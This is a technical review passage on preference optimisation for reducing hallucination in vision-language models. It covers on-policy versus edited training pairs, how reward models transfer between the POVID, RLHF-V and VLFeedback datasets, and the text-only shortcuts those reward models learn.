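A fixed threshold is awkward for long responses, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 100-token caption with a typical token probability of 0.55 has a probability of about $e^{-60}$, or $10^{-26}$. A model's own captions can be this improbable, since there are so many ways to describe a bowl of oranges. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem in their measurements by averaging the log-probability over the tokens.

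### Why an unlikely response is hard to learn

The argument starts from the KL penalty in the objective that DPO shares with reinforcement learning. Written out, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the trained model gives a response a probability of 0.5, the logarithm in the penalty, and so the penalty itself, grows without limit as the reference model's probability for that response approaches zero. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model can "never" learn a response whose starting probability is near zero.

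The gradient of the DPO loss shows what happens during training. With $r^+$ and $r^-$ again standing for $\beta$ times the logarithm of each response's probability ratio, it is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma(r^- - r^+)\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(r^- - r^+)$ scales the step, starting at 0.5 and shrinking as $r^+$ grows.

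Suppose training raises the probability of the chosen response from $e^{-60}$ to $e^{-30}$ and leaves that of the rejected one unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, $r^+$ is now 3 and the factor is 0.05, a tenth of its initial value. The chosen response is now ten trillion times as likely, but the model will still practically never write it.

*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) repeats this argument and claims that $r^+$ goes to infinity as the reference probability approaches zero. That isn't true at the start of training, when the model being trained and the reference model are identical, so $r^+$ is zero however unlikely the response is. It grows only as the model being trained makes the response more probable.

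Yang and colleagues apply the argument to three ways of building pairs:

- **Corruption.** The chosen response is on-policy if the model imitated that reference answer during fine-tuning, but the rejected one, with GPT-4V's errors, may not be.
- **Correction.** The rejected response is on-policy, but the corrected one may not be.
- **Ranking the model's own samples.** Both responses are on-policy.

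They credit on-policy data for the strong results of RLAIF-V, which ranks the model's own samples. On-policy data can't be the whole explanation, because in He and colleagues' comparison, ranking by separate claims did far better than ranking whole responses.

### Is "never" right?

"Never" is too strong. A language model computes its probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero, so every response has one too. The cost of learning an unlikely response is large but finite. Suppose a response starts at $e^{-60}$ and ends at 0.5, while all other responses shrink by half:

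$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{e^{-60}} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{1} \approx 29.7 - 0.3 \approx 29.3$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 2.9 units of reward. A response would justify this penalty if it scored 6 higher than all the others. The exact solution described earlier multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a lead of 6 raises the response's probability by a factor of $e^{60}$ relative to the others, which brings it to 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same lead means that a judge prefers the response 99.75% of the time, which is a strong but plausible preference for a true caption over a false one.

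In practice, the response's probability rises slowly, because the factor in the gradient shrinks as it rises. The factor has fallen to about 0.003 by the time the probability reaches 0.5 (if the rejected response's probability hasn't changed), and training may well end long before that.

But the model doesn't need to reproduce the whole response. When an annotator changes "There is a banana next to it" to "There are more oranges next to it", the aim is for the model to mention oranges at that point, in whatever words. Only a few tokens need to change, and the new ones may already have been fairly likely before training. The argument for using the model's own responses is stronger when the alternative is captions that GPT-4V has rewritten throughout.

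### Imitating the corrections first

Yang and colleagues' method, OPA-DPO (for "on-policy alignment"), changes the starting model so that the corrections are no longer unlikely. It has four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 prompts from the RLAIF-V dataset.
2. GPT-4V sees the image, the answer and RLAIF-V's preferred response, and repairs any wrong sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. LLaVA-1.5 learns to imitate the repaired answers and RLAIF-V's preferred responses, in two passes through the data. The resulting model becomes the reference model for DPO.
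4. DPO trains the model to prefer both kinds of text to its original answer.

The loss in the last step has two extra terms. One trains the model to give a chosen response a higher probability with the intact image than with a copy in which 30% of the pixels are masked. The other penalises any fall in the probability of a chosen response, which plain DPO allows. Without the image term, the 7B model got stuck repeating itself in 15.7% of AMBER captions, compared with 0.6% with the full loss.

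The loss also weights each sentence by how severe its hallucinations are. According to the paper, this concentrates training on the errors, but its published weights are higher for a sentence without errors (2.5) than for one that is completely wrong (1.0).

The table separates the effects of imitation (step 3) and DPO (step 4). Lower is better except for coverage.

| Model | Training | AMBER captions with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench responses with a false object |
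|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| | Imitation only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| | DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| | Both | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 31.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| | Imitation only | 21.4% | 54.1% | 31.3% |
| | DPO only | 27.5% | 50.4% | 32.7% |
| | Both | 12.8% | 48.3% | 16.3% |

Combining the imitation step with DPO works best, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data. The models given both steps also had extra training on corrected answers, which helps by itself and even raises coverage. For the 7B model, DPO lowers the AMBER rate by 12.1 points without the imitation step and by 11.6 points after it, so the two gains roughly add up. The 13B model is better evidence for the theory, because DPO lowers its rate by 4.3 points without the step and by 8.6 after it. A stricter test would have the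 model first imitate good answers to unrelated prompts, which gives it extra training without making these corrections much more likely.

Yang and colleagues also measured how far training moved the 7B model, using 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. Plain DPO hardly changed the probability of the revised answers. The average KL divergence per token from the original model was 0.04 after plain DPO, 0.28 after imitation and 0.37 after both steps. Most of the movement therefore comes from imitation, which has no KL penalty. Plain DPO with a smaller $\beta$ would be a useful comparison, because it would also loosen the penalty.

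RLAIF-V, with 16,000 pairs, brought the 7B model's hallucination rates to 16.2% on AMBER and 16.0% on Object HalBench. OPA-DPO achieved lower rates on both with 4,800 examples, though its reference answers had already been through RLAIF-V's sampling and labelling. OPA-DPO does worse on coverage (47.9% against 50.4%) and on MMHal-Bench (2.83 against 3.00). Yang and colleagues describe their OPA-DPO models as slightly conservative, meaning that they leave out uncertain details and answer "yes" less often.

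### Choosing among the model's current answers

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion as Yang and colleagues from two observations. The first is that the best model under the objective is a reweighted version of the reference model, so a response whose probability starts near zero stays near zero if the weight is bounded. But the weight is $e^{r/\beta}$, which can be enormous, as the calculation above shows.

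Their second observation is that a model's most probable hallucination stays dominant after off-policy training. Suppose a picture shows a cup and a napkin but no banana. After the words "Next to the bowl is a", the model gives "banana" a probability of 0.6, "cup" 0.3 and "napkin" 0.1, and the next word in the training text is "napkin". Yu and colleagues claim that a training step on "napkin" cannot narrow the gap between "banana" and "cup".

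The proof has a sign error, and its own equations imply that the gap does narrow. It also assumes that training uses the imitation loss rather than DPO and changes only the model's last layer. Under those assumptions, one step of size 1 takes the three probabilities to 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31. Small steps of this kind still won't lift "cup" above "banana". But "napkin", the word in the training text, overtakes "banana" at the next step, by 0.56 to 0.25, and the claim explicitly excludes that word. So the observation doesn't show that off-policy training fails to correct the error.

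The experiments are more convincing than the theory. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier, based on Qwen2-VL-7B, to estimate the probability that a response contains any hallucination. They trained it on 8,400 LLaVA answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model that received a reference answer and a list of objects instead of the image. The classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of unseen examples, but its true accuracy may differ because some of DeepSeek-V3's labels may be wrong.

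The first round of training is actually off-policy. It uses reference answers as the chosen responses, partly to teach the model to write at greater length. In the second round, the updated model writes five responses per prompt. The one with the lowest estimated probability of hallucination becomes the chosen response, and the one with the highest becomes the rejected response. Prompts drop out if all five responses fall on the same side of 0.5. Each pair then gets a weight in the loss, based on a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties:

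$$w = \frac{\nu^2 - 1}{(1+\nu e^{d})(1+\nu e^{-d})} + \frac{2}{\nu+1}, \qquad d = r^+ - r^-$$

With $\nu = 3$, the value they use, a pair has a weight of 1 when $d$ is 0, 0.75 when $d$ is 2 or −2, and close to 0.5 when $d$ is very large either way. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the model barely favours either response, and less to pairs where it strongly favours one. If it strongly favours the rejected response, the pair may be mislabelled.

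Here are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B after different versions of the second round:

| Second round | Object HalBench responses with a false object | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 50% |
| Reference answers as the chosen responses | 24.3% | 48% |
| Model's own chosen responses | 13.7% | 34% |
| Same, without dropping any prompts | 19.0% | 65% |
| Model's own chosen responses, with weights | 12.3% | 30% |

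The second and third rows are the most direct test of on-policy chosen responses, since only the chosen responses differ. The model's own responses work much better. Part of the gap may be because the first round had already used reference answers, so the model had less left to learn from them. But the off-policy pairs still halved the Object HalBench rate, which is strong evidence that a model can learn from them.

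The fourth row shows that on-policy data isn't enough by itself. When Yu and colleagues kept every prompt, the training set nearly doubled, but the model hallucinated in 65% of its MMHal-Bench answers, slightly more than before any training (61%).

The full method also worked for LLaVA-1.5-13B, cutting its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 52% to 25%. According to the paper, this surpasses GPT-4V, which had a rate of 28%. But GPT-4V had a higher average grade on the same test (3.49 against 3.36), and its AMBER captions covered more of the annotated objects (67.1% against 47.9%).

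### Sampling throughout training

Yu and colleagues collect new responses once per round, whereas in online DPO the model writes new responses throughout training. Amirloo and colleagues tested online DPO by training LLaVA 1.6-7B, with the larger LLaVA 1.6-34B ranking its responses. They also tested mixed DPO, which chooses with equal probability between a pair from the existing dataset and a newly sampled one. Higher is better in every column.

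| Prompts | Pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No training | 86.41 | 2.71 | 78.96 | 68.13 |
| POVID | Existing | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 73.48 |
| | Online | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 68.45 |
| | Mixed | 88.03 | 3.10 | 82.75 | 74.53 |
| RLHF-V | Existing | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 64.26 |
| | Online | 85.40 | 3.27 | 79.66 | 68.13 |
| | Mixed | 85.57 | 3.16 | 78.46 | 67.82 |

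With POVID's prompts, the existing pairs did better on POPE and recall, and online sampling did better on helpfulness. Mixed DPO kept both advantages. With RLHF-V's prompts, online sampling did better on nearly every test. Amirloo and colleagues say it did better on all of them, but it scored slightly lower on the original MMHal-Bench (3.10 against 3.15).

This pattern partly fits the theory. POVID's chosen responses are probably on-policy because they come from LLaVA's own instruction data, while RLHF-V's contain other models' sentences and human corrections. Online sampling should therefore help more with RLHF-V, and it does. But on MMHal-Bench-V, it reduces hallucination no more than RLHF-V's existing pairs do.

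Amirloo and colleagues also generated the rejected responses for Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling, which needs no judge, during training instead of beforehand. This raised the MMHal-Bench-V score from 2.71 to 2.99 but slightly lowered recall, from 75.6% to 74.1%.

Ordinary online DPO needs a judge, and the judge's quality matters. When LLaVA 1.6-7B judged its own responses to POVID's prompts, its MMHal-Bench-V score was 2.72, no better than without training. With the 34B model as judge, the score was 2.94. The 34B model also agreed more often with the labels on existing pairs, matching 91% to 99% of them, depending on the dataset, compared with 79% to 93% for the 7B model.

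### When every sample contains the same error

Ranking can't remove an error that every sample contains, and this becomes much more likely as the error becomes more frequent. If a model mentions a banana that isn't in the image in 80% of its captions, two samples will both contain the error 64% of the time, and five samples will all contain it 33% of the time. At 99%, all five will contain it 95% of the time. Ranking therefore produces the fewest useful pairs for the most persistent errors.

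Yu and colleagues' filter keeps such errors out of the chosen responses, but it does so by discarding the prompts on which the model most needs help. OPA-DPO can use these prompts because GPT-4V edits the answers. However, the model must first learn to imitate GPT-4V's corrections, including any errors they contain.

*Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) argues that edited responses lie partly outside what the model would write, and instead uses hints to get better responses from the model itself, much as HalluVL-DPO does. A hint can't make a response more likely when the model writes without it, but it can find correct responses that ordinary sampling would usually miss. If 99% of the model's captions mention the banana, the captions that omit it have a combined probability of 1%. By the same formula as before, with $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of only 0.46 would be enough to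 raise that to 50%.

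## How well does a reward model trained on one dataset judge another?

Methods that rank a model's own responses need a judge. A reward model trained on an existing preference dataset would need no annotators and would score each response in a single pass. But it would have to judge responses unlike those it learned from. For example, RLHF-V's chosen responses contain human corrections, which a model's fresh captions lack. Two studies tested how well reward models handle such differences by having them judge pairs from datasets built differently from their training data.

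### How the transfer test works

The researchers set aside some pairs from each dataset and train one reward model per dataset on the rest. Every reward model then scores the held-out pairs from all the datasets. A reward model's held-out accuracy on a dataset is the share of that dataset's held-out pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. With three datasets there are nine accuracies. Three measure how well a reward model judges new pairs from its own dataset, and the other six measure transfer to a different dataset.

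A reward model that has learned nothing relevant to a dataset ranks about 50% of the dataset's pairs correctly. An accuracy of 12% means the model has learned a rule that separates the two responses in most pairs but ranks them in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would give an accuracy of 88%. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour short captions will systematically choose the worse caption if annotators built the other dataset by adding objects that a caption had left out, such as a cup or a knife.

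Chance alone can explain accuracies slightly below 50%. On 400 pairs, random guessing scores between 45% and 55% in about 19 out of 20 tests.

### The results for LLaVA

Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models on POVID (corruption), RLHF-V (correction) and VLFeedback (ranking). These are the percentages of held-out pairs that each one ranked correctly:

| Base model | Training pairs | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V | Tested on VLFeedback |
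|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POVID | 99 | 24 | 56 |
| | RLHF-V | 12 | 86 | 52 |
| | VLFeedback | 61 | 54 | 81 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B | POVID | 99 | 34 | 59 |
| | VLFeedback | 76 | 53 | 82 |

Every reward model does well on its own dataset. The one trained on POVID is almost perfect there, but gets only 24% on RLHF-V with LLaVA-1.5 and 34% with LLaVA-1.6. The LLaVA-1.5 model trained on RLHF-V gets only 12% on POVID. Amirloo and colleagues report no LLaVA-1.6 model trained on RLHF-V alone. They also don't say how many pairs they held out, but even with 50 pairs, chance would almost never produce an accuracy as low as 12%.

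VLFeedback transfers best, which Amirloo and colleagues attribute to its greater size and diversity. Reward models trained on it correctly judge 61% and 76% of the POVID pairs, but they barely beat chance on RLHF-V.

### Do the reward models recognise edited text?

Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned to recognise which response had been edited. Their wording is ambiguous about RLHF-V. Read literally, it means that both reward models prefer the original text, but in RLHF-V the original text is the rejected response, so a model with that preference could not get 86% on RLHF-V. The numbers fit a different reading, in which the model trained on POVID prefers unedited text and the model trained on RLHF-V prefers edited text.

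In the oranges example, a reward model trained on POVID would therefore favour the caption with the banana over the annotator's correction, because the banana caption is unedited.

A length rule learned from one dataset could also backfire on another. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, the other transfer study, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that the chosen response is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that a reward model would get by following only one simple rule. The figures for the length rules assume that the two responses are never equally long.

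| Rule | POVID | RLHF-V | VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the unedited text | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Prefer the edited text | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Prefer the shorter text | 68.5 | 32.2 | 40.2 |
| Prefer the longer text | 31.5 | 67.8 | 59.8 |

The LLaVA-1.5 reward model trained on POVID scored 99%, 24% and 56%, closest to the first row. The one trained on RLHF-V scored 12%, 86% and 52%, closest to the second row. Length may contribute to these results, but a preference for longer text can't lower accuracy on POVID to 12%.

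However, the hypothesis doesn't explain what GPT-4V's edits in POVID have in common with the human edits in RLHF-V, and they must share something for the rule to carry over. Perhaps both make the wording less predictable. Language models wrote the original texts in both datasets, and an outside editor is likely to add words that a model would not have generated. A reward model made from LLaVA could probably detect this, since LLaVA was trained to predict words, including those in POVID's chosen responses.

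Amirloo and colleagues support their hypothesis with a reward model that was trained on both datasets and judged both fairly well, but many other explanations would predict the same result. A more direct test would be to reword true sentences without changing their meaning and check whether the reward model's scores change.

### The results for InternVL2

Li and colleagues repeated the transfer test in 2025 with the same three datasets and a newer model, InternVL2-8B. They also trained reward models on random subsets of VLFeedback to see how much its size matters. The figures are again percentages of held-out pairs:

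| Training pairs | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V | Tested on VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID (16,000 instructions) | 100.0 | 47.8 | 60.0 |
| RLHF-V (5,000) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 67.5 |
| VLFeedback (79,000) | 89.5 | 69.0 | 87.1 |
| VLFeedback (5,000) | 88.5 | 68.3 | 86.4 |
| VLFeedback (3,000) | 90.3 | 67.3 | 86.3 |

With the full datasets, accuracy averages 91.4% within a dataset and 68.1% across datasets. VLFeedback again transfers best and POVID worst. With only 400 RLHF-V pairs in the test set, the 47.8% result is indistinguishable from guessing, although Li and colleagues describe it as worse than random. None of their reward models shows the strong reversal that Amirloo and colleagues found.

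Cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000 hardly changes the results of reward models trained on it. The model trained on the smallest subset still scores 67.3% on RLHF-V, compared with 47.8% for the one trained on POVID, and 90.3% on POVID, compared with 75.0% for the one trained on RLHF-V. So VLFeedback's size can't be the main reason for its advantage.

The test equalises the number of instructions rather than the number of pairs, though. VLFeedback has just under five pairs per instruction, so 3,000 instructions yield about 14,500 pairs, which is close to POVID's 16,000 but nearly three times as many as RLHF-V has. A random subset also keeps VLFeedback's mixture of sources and twelve models, so the advantage could come from this mixture or from the use of ranking.

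Some of the transfer to POVID may also be easier than it looks, because VLFeedback takes some of its prompts from the same LLaVA instruction data as POVID. Li and colleagues kept training and test images separate, but don't say whether they did this across datasets or only within each one.

### What a low transfer score can mean

The three datasets use somewhat different criteria for which response is better. VLFeedback's labels depend on helpfulness and ethics as well as accuracy, so a perfect detector of false statements would perform at chance on pairs where both responses are accurate. This difference in criteria partly explains the POVID-trained model's score of 60.0% on VLFeedback.

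*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models for text. Its datasets differ in their prompts, the style and source of their responses, and how annotators chose between responses. All of these change at once when a reward model is tested on another dataset, so the paper doesn't attribute the drop in accuracy to any one of them.

The results for POVID and RLHF-V are easier to interpret, because both datasets mark the response with fewer errors as chosen. A reward model that had learned to check text against the image should do well on both. Differences in prompts and subjects might lower its accuracy, but they wouldn't normally make it score the rejected response higher in most pairs.

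### Why do the two studies disagree?

For a reward model trained on RLHF-V and tested on POVID, Amirloo and colleagues report 12% and Li and colleagues report 75.0%. The gap is too large to be chance. Both studies used the same versions of the datasets, with about 5,700 pairs in RLHF-V and about 17,000 in POVID, so the datasets don't explain the difference.

The base model is one candidate. Accuracy rises with newer models in two of the transfer tests:

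| Transfer | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA 1.6-7B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID to RLHF-V | 24 | 34 | 47.8 |
| VLFeedback to POVID | 61 | 76 | 89.5 |

A model that reads images better may depend less on traces of editing. But each step here adds only 10 to 15 points, while the disagreement is 63 points. Li and colleagues also tested InternVL2 with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. The larger versions were better overall, but at every size the reward model trained on POVID did poorly on RLHF-V. The missing LLaVA-1.6 result for RLHF-V would show whether the 12% is peculiar to LLaVA-1.5.

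LLaVA was already trained on POVID's reference answers, which might also matter. If training on RLHF-V teaches a LLaVA reward model to give lower scores to text it can easily predict, those answers would be marked down most. But InternVL2's developers may have used the same instruction data, in which case this explanation fails.

The amount of training also differs greatly. Li and colleagues went through each dataset once, which for 5,265 RLHF-V pairs at 128 pairs per step makes about 41 steps. Amirloo and colleagues report 4,000 steps of 32 pairs for their reward model. If those settings applied to RLHF-V, the model was trained on each pair at least 22 times, which would have given it far more opportunity to learn subtle traces of editing. Amirloo and colleagues also used twice the learning rate.

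How the researchers split the data probably matters less. Li and colleagues made sure that no image appeared in both the training and test parts of a dataset, and Amirloo and colleagues don't mention such a check. Shared images could inflate accuracy within a dataset, but they wouldn't lower accuracy on another dataset to 12%. The training loss that Amirloo and colleagues print also has an extra logarithm, which would be undefined whenever the rejected response scores higher, so it is presumably a misprint.

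Neither paper resolves the discrepancy, and Li and colleagues don't discuss it. One could separate the effect of the base model from that of the training by training LLaVA-1.5 on RLHF-V for a single pass, testing it on POVID, and then continuing to 4,000 steps.

So far, the edited-text hypothesis fits the LLaVA results but not the InternVL2 ones. If training on RLHF-V had mainly taught InternVL2 to favour edited text, it could not have reached 75.0% on POVID. Its 47.8% when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V is harder to interpret, because a preference for unedited text and some real ability to check the image could cancel out.

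The two RLHF-V reward models were almost equally accurate on RLHF-V, at 86% and 87.0%, so testing them only on that dataset would have shown little difference between them.

### A judge that needs no preference training

The LLaVA 1.6 models that served as judges for online DPO had no preference training. Amirloo and colleagues tested them on the same held-out pairs as their reward models. Each judge saw the image, the question and both responses, with instructions to choose the response that contains less hallucination and more helpful information, and to explain why. The table compares the prompted models with the reward models made from LLaVA 1.6-7B, in percent of pairs:

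| Judge | POVID | RLHF-V | VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6-34B, prompted | 98.6 | 93.9 | 90.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B, prompted | 93.0 | 81.9 | 79.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B, trained on POVID | 99 | 34 | 59 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B, trained on VLFeedback | 76 | 53 | 82 |

The 34B model agrees with the labels of all three datasets, which no reward model in either study does. Its size may explain part of this, but not all of it, because the 7B model picks the right response in 82% of the RLHF-V pairs when prompted, while a reward model made from it and trained on POVID gets 34%. The 7B model could already judge these pairs before the training, but the reward model did not use that ability. Even on VLFeedback, training on 80,000 examples gave a score only three points higher than prompting.

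The prompted model has an easier task because it gets both captions together. It can detect that one mentions a banana and the other more oranges, then check that detail. A reward model has to score each caption separately. It also has to learn what matters from the labels, whereas the prompted model has this stated in its prompt.

Some of LLaVA's agreement with POVID may come from having seen the reference answers in training rather than from careful checking, so RLHF-V is the better test. On VLFeedback, the 34B model reproduces GPT-4V's choices 91% of the time, but GPT-4V agreed with human annotators much less often. The 91% figure therefore shows that the two models have similar preferences, but it is little evidence of how often either is right. Judges often favour whichever response comes first, but Amirloo and colleagues looked for this and found no noticeable bias.

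Prompting also beat training in a newer study, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). On a test called MMRB2, Qwen3-VL-32B was right in 64.6% of comparisons when prompted as a judge, while a reward model based on it was right in 59.9%. MMRB2 also covers generated and edited images, so it is only partly about hallucination. Prompting takes more compute, because the judge writes out a judgement for each order of the two responses, while the reward model needs one pass per response.

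### Are deliberate errors bad training data?

When ByteDance built the reward model for Seed1.5-VL, a vision-language model from 2025, its developers stated that pairs made by inserting errors often generalise badly, because the reward model learns the pattern that separates edited from original text. This isn't independent confirmation, since two of the three studies they cited are those of Amirloo and colleagues and of Li, Wen and colleagues, but it does show that a large developer acted on the evidence.

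For their synthetic data, ByteDance's developers instead had a model answer questions with known answers, and ranked the responses by whether they were correct and followed the required format. They also used a model that compares two responses directly, in both orders, instead of the usual approach of scoring each one separately. They report that this was more robust but give no figures. They still used some edited text. To add variety to the data, their annotators also picked out responses that needed only small corrections.

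*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* provides evidence against a general rule. The researchers took captions from the web and made the rejected versions mostly by small automatic edits. For example, in a caption about two brown horses beside a red fence, a program changes the fence to blue. Other edits shuffle the caption's clauses or replace its ending with another caption's. The remaining 15% of the rejected texts are captions of a different image. The program needs no language model and builds 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

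Training the reward model leaves Qwen3-VL unchanged and adjusts only a single layer that turns its internal features into a score. Training on 15,000 pairs of edited captions gives scores 3 to 4 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench and 2 to 5 points higher on VL-RewardBench than training on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, which ranks a model's own responses. Both benchmarks consist of labelled response pairs from outside the training data. The edited captions also give better results on the hallucination questions, even though RLAIF-V is designed to reduce hallucination.

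This is probably because swapping one colour for another leaves the author, length and style almost unchanged, so a reward model has less to exploit. GPT-4V's edits in POVID are much freer. A random swap can still make a caption sound odd, though, and a reward model can learn to detect that without the image. The researchers also didn't test the method on corrected responses such as those in RLHF-V, where a preference for unedited text would do the most damage.

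The comparison with RLAIF-V also depends on leaving Qwen3-VL unchanged. Training the whole model on the same RLAIF-V pairs raised its accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%.

In two variations, the chosen and rejected responses differed in more than one fact. A reward model trained only to reject captions of other images reached 99% on its training task, but did worse on Multimodal RewardBench than Qwen3-VL without this training. Another, trained to prefer human captions over a model's captions of the same images, got 36% on that benchmark, again well below chance. It had apparently learned to recognise the author instead of checking the caption. Chosen and rejected responses can therefore differ systematically even when neither has been edited.

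### Newer tests

No one seems to have published a similar dataset-by-dataset table for the preference datasets of 2026. Researchers now mostly train on large mixtures and report scores on shared benchmarks, which can miss failures that such a table would show. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, two reward models trained on different halves of the same edits had similar benchmark scores but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

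Adding training data can even raise a reward model's accuracy on one benchmark while lowering it on another. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) expanded a reward model's training data from 470,000 to 942,000 pairs by adding other preference data without filtering it. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.9% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench but fell from 79.3% to 74.2% on Multimodal RewardBench.

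## Do the reward models look at the image?

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, the source of the InternVL2 transfer results, Li and colleagues also tested their reward models without the image, and accuracy hardly changed. The models had learned text-only shortcuts, patterns in the wording that predict the preferred response. It is harder to establish how much they also use the image.

### Taking the image away

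Li and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset with and without images. They then tested each model with and without images on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The figures are the percentages of pairs the models ranked correctly.

| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| Without | Without | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
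| Without | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| With images | Without | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

The model in the second row was never given an image, yet it picked the right response in 99.5% of the POVID pairs. The text alone is therefore enough to do well on these test sets, so high accuracy on them is not evidence that a reward model can detect hallucination.

The last row covers the ordinary reward models, which were trained with images. Their small drop doesn't prove that they ignore the image when they have it. Suppose a rejected caption mentions a banana that isn't there and also contains a phrase typical of GPT-4V. A model could use both clues when it has the image. Without the image, it could still identify the rejected caption from the phrase, so its accuracy would stay the same even though the image had contributed to its score.

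The effect is larger than average on VLFeedback, where the share of wrong answers rises from 12.9% to 17.5%. Some of that rise may occur only because the model had never had to work without an image. A more informative test would keep both responses and change the picture. If one response mentions a banana that isn't there, and a banana is then added to the table in the picture, a reward model that uses the image should change its preference.

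Guessing complicates such comparisons, because it already gives 50%. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. Two benchmarks in that paper looked alike before the correction, with 83% and 85% of accuracy surviving without the image. After it, the figures were 27% and 66%. For Li and colleagues' ordinary reward models, the correction changes little: $(88.5 - 50)/(91.4 - 50)$ is 0.93, so 93% of their accuracy above chance survives.

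### When the shortcut fails

The text-only models did well on their own datasets but poorly on the others. Li and colleagues used these failures to examine the ordinary reward models, with a measure they call Shortcut-Failure Degradation.

Shortcut-Failure Degradation is an ordinary reward model's accuracy on the test pairs that a text-only model gets right, minus its accuracy on the pairs that the text-only model gets wrong. Both models start from the same weights and train on the same dataset, such as POVID, and the test pairs come from another, such as RLHF-V. If the ordinary model gets 80% of the first group right and 40% of the second, the degradation is 40 points.

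Across the six transfers between datasets, the gap averaged 39.5 points and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5. The ordinary models therefore tend to fail on the same pairs as the text-only models. Li and colleagues conclude that text-only shortcuts dominate the scores.

Some of the gap could arise because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose half the pairs are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, with no other connection between their errors. The pairs that the text-only model gets wrong will mostly be hard. The ordinary model will then get 76% of the pairs right when the text-only model is also right, and 57% when the text-only model is wrong, a gap of 19 points without any shared shortcut.

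Difficulty of this kind can't explain the largest gap. Accuracy on the first group is at most 100%, so a gap of 57.5 points means the ordinary model got at most 42.5% of the second group right. If those pairs were merely too hard, it would get about 50% right by guessing. To do worse, it must rely on the same misleading rule as the text-only model, unless many of the labels are wrong. One could measure the effect of difficulty by dividing the pairs with a second reward model that does take images as input, preferably one built from a different vision-language model. Li and colleagues report no such control.

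A reward model can be right to agree with a text-only model, because a response that contradicts itself or doesn't answer the question is worse whatever the image shows. *BaseReward* (2025) found that text-only preference data can make a reward model better at judging multimodal tasks, particularly in safety and mathematics. Relying on the wording becomes a problem when a reward model learns a pattern that holds in only one dataset.

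### Where the shortcuts come from

Length is the most obvious pattern the text-only models could use, because the chosen response tends to be the shorter one in POVID and the longer one in VLFeedback and RLHF-V. But always choosing the shorter response would give only 68.5% accuracy on POVID, compared with the text-only model's 99.5%. Li and colleagues also removed pairs from each test set to balance the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The text-only models lost a little accuracy but still did very well, so they must have used other patterns too.

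POVID has a subtler shortcut. When GPT-4V inserts an error, it often adds an irrelevant description too. Asked what is in a bowl, for example, the original answer might be "oranges" and the altered one "bananas, glowing in the afternoon light". A reward model can reject the second answer because it mentions the light, without checking the fruit against the image. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded both responses in one such pair, neither the ordinary nor the text-only reward model preferred the right answer. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

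*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, the paper about small automatic edits to captions, explains why irrelevant details matter to a reward model. Under idealised conditions, and with a loss that compares every chosen response in a batch with every rejected one, the best possible score is essentially

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C$$

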